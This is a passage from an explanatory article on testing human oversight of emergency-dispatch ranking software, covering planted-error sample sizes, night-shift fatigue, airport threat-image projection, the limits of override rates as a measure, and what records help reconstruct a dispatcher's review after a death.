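| Late in a night shift | 7 | 3 | 10 | 49 |

Oversight here prevents 75% of the errors when the dispatcher is rested and 35% late at night. If the centre reported only the 55% average, it would understate the rested rate and overstate the late-night rate.

Testers need to count false interventions because an overseer can catch more errors simply by objecting more often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers. Showing them a detailed record of the work under review cut their miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. With the record, they caught 7 more of the 500 flawed items and wrongly rejected 105 more of the 500 correct ones.

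The test should also help explain why the dispatcher missed calls. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. After the session, the testers could show her the notes on each call she missed and ask her to rank it from scratch. If she now puts the man near the top, she probably overlooked him, and a break or a clearer screen might help. If she still leaves him in ninth place, she may need training.

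A further session without the software would help separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the centre wants to claim that its dispatchers miss fewer than 5% of errors. If they really missed 5%, their chance of catching 58 independent errors in a row would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5.1%. Their chance of catching 59 would be about 4.9%. A test with 59 planted errors, all caught, therefore supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect:

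(1 − u)ⁿ = α

Here n is the number of planted errors, u is the upper limit on the miss rate, and α is 5% for 95% confidence. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit at 3/n. For 59 errors, that gives 5.1%.

If the dispatchers miss one error, the centre needs 93 errors in the test to support the same claim. It needs 124 if they miss two and 153 if they miss three. The centre has to choose the number beforehand, because it can no longer claim 95% confidence if it keeps adding errors until the result looks good.

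Even a perfect score does not rule out failures. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), which discusses samples of 59 runs in engineering, warns that the method does not exclude rare events. The test is also hard to pass. Dispatchers who miss only 2% of errors would catch all 59 about 30% of the time, and the rested dispatcher in the table, who misses 20%, would have almost no chance. A centre might reasonably accept a higher miss rate, but it should choose the figure before seeing the results. If it allowed a 30% miss rate, it would need about 120 planted errors to have an 80% chance of showing that the rested dispatcher met the standard.

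The errors also have to be independent, meaning that missing one does not make missing another more likely. Errors shown to the same person are seldom independent, because a struggling dispatcher may miss several. A standard correction divides the total number of errors by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number each person sees and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If 20 dispatchers see 6 errors each and ρ is 0.1, the 120 errors count as only 80 independent ones. With 10 dispatchers, the 60 errors would count as 40, which is too few.

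Keeping the test realistic adds to the time it takes. At 30 calls an hour, a two-hour session covers 60 calls. If the software misplaces 2% of them, as in the earlier example, the session will contain about one error. The testers could plant six, but errors would then be five times as common as in real work and probably easier to catch.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this effect in students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T normally appeared in 10% of trials. In one version, the researchers mixed in extra trials with a T, raising the share to 25%, and the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Later experiments suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly improved detection of the kind of target planted. A test with many errors will therefore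 probably overstate how well overseers perform, especially if the errors all look alike.

Twenty dispatchers each doing two two-hour sessions would use 80 hours of staff time, plus the doctors' work. A provider with many customers can spread the cost across them, but a small centre would struggle to test on this scale alone.

### Why daytime results do not cover the night

The calculation assumes that the test resembles the actual work. If dispatchers catch all 59 errors at two in the afternoon, the result supports a claim about their performance at that hour, but not necessarily on a night shift, when a dispatcher may be short of sleep and alone, and may have seen hours of correct rankings.

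The provider would need to test dispatchers at night to learn how fatigue affects their performance. It cannot just subtract a few points for fatigue, because dispatchers might check more carefully at night, as the students in Berlin did, or they might get much worse.

The number of errors that test needs depends on the difference it has to detect. It needs about 39 independent errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 20% to 25%, it needs about 1,100 in each. A small test that finds no difference between day and night may therefore have missed a modest one.

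The night session must also follow a real shift. Someone who slept all afternoon and came in at 4 a.m. for the test would be at the low point of the body clock but would not have worked the preceding hours.

### Testing impaired people

The test can use dispatchers who are already tired from their rostered shifts, so it doesn't have to make anyone more tired. Someone else must cover the live desk, and the session should fall within the shift so that it doesn't delay anyone's sleep. Staff may find it hard to refuse an employer's request, so the testers should report only group results and not show managers individual scores. If the test shows that night staff are missing dangerous errors, the centre must act at once, without waiting for the final report.

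The centre should test whether its safeguards work, without giving its dispatchers alcohol. A laboratory could study drunk volunteers under medical supervision, but the centre doesn't need to know how well a drunk dispatcher ranks calls, since it should never let one do it. In a simulation, a sober dispatcher could stop responding at an agreed moment without warning her colleagues, and the testers could time how long it takes before a second person takes over or the calls go to a neighbouring centre. The same drill covers sudden illness.

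People may try harder in simulations because they know they are being tested. Airports partly avoid this by testing security officers during real screening. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of passengers' bags, then display a message that the threat was fictional. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

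*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that trained officers at one European airport detected 88% of the threat images planted in their scans, so they would have failed a 5% limit on misses. Officers who rated a sample of 600 images judged that 34% contained an unrealistic scenario or a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe. The figure rose to 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray. If officers learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they detect real weapons.

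A dispatch centre can't copy this method safely. Moving a real caller down the list to see whether anyone notices could kill him, and a fictional caller would take attention away from real ones. The centre can instead have a rested doctor re-rank a sample of real calls afterwards, without seeing what the software or the dispatcher did. The sample should include calls whose ranking the dispatcher didn't change, since those contain the errors she missed. A random sample of 200 calls will contain only about four errors, so the centre should add calls from patients who turned out to be seriously ill.

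### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change, is easy to collect but means little unless somebody also knows how often the system was wrong. In each of these hypothetical centres, dispatchers change 10 of every 1,000 rankings.

| Hypothetical centre | Software errors | Errors corrected | Needless changes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, attentive staff | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
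| Poor software, inattentive staff | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poor software, changes at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

All three have an override rate of 1%. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls after a software update, the software may have improved, or the dispatchers may have started to trust it too much.

Frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026). It therefore recommends reviewing individual cases as well as recording how often overseers reject or correct outputs, their reasons and the time they spend. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because staff who fell short could meet it by changing correct rankings.

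The number of complaints is also a poor guide to whether oversight is effective. According to the same paper, people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. In emergency dispatch, callers will usually not even know that software set their place in the queue.

### Reconstructing a review

When the man with the aching jaw dies, an investigator will want to know what the dispatcher could have done about his call. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a web forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw, which model version and confidence score were involved, and whether the clinician could still intervene. The thread is not official guidance, and Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records. But another contributor, Royce Priem,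 rightly notes that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can recover them unless the system records them then.

| Record | What an investigator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Screen contents, software version and confidence score | Whether his symptoms were visible | Whether she read them |
| Times when his call arrived, appeared on screen and changed position | Whether she had time to act | What she was doing in between |
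| Waiting calls, alerts and radio traffic | Whether one person could have checked everything | How she divided her attention |
| Name of the overseer, hours on duty and handovers | Who was responsible and for how long | How tired she was |
| Changes she made and reasons she gave at the time | What she corrected and why | Why she left other calls alone |

Her reasons are most useful if she gives them at the time, because after the death she could easily write an explanation that fits the outcome. But asking for a written reason each time discourages overrides, so one click on a short list of reasons would usually be enough. The centre should also keep the records for longer than the Act's six-month minimum if inquests or lawsuits often start after that.

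Even complete records cannot directly show whether the dispatcher was paying attention. If the man's entry was on the screen for 40 seconds, she may have read it and agreed with the ranking, or she may have been looking at the radio. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research that recorded airport officers' eye movements to study how, when and why they miss threats. An eye tracker could show that the dispatcher looked at the word "nausea", but not that she connected it with a heart attack.

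An investigator can still draw cautious conclusions from what she did around the same time. If she moved two other callers with equally subtle symptoms in the ten minutes before his call, she was probably reading the list. If she had changed nothing since one o'clock, she may have stopped checking, or the software may have been right all night until then. A doctor could help tell which by re-ranking the earlier calls.
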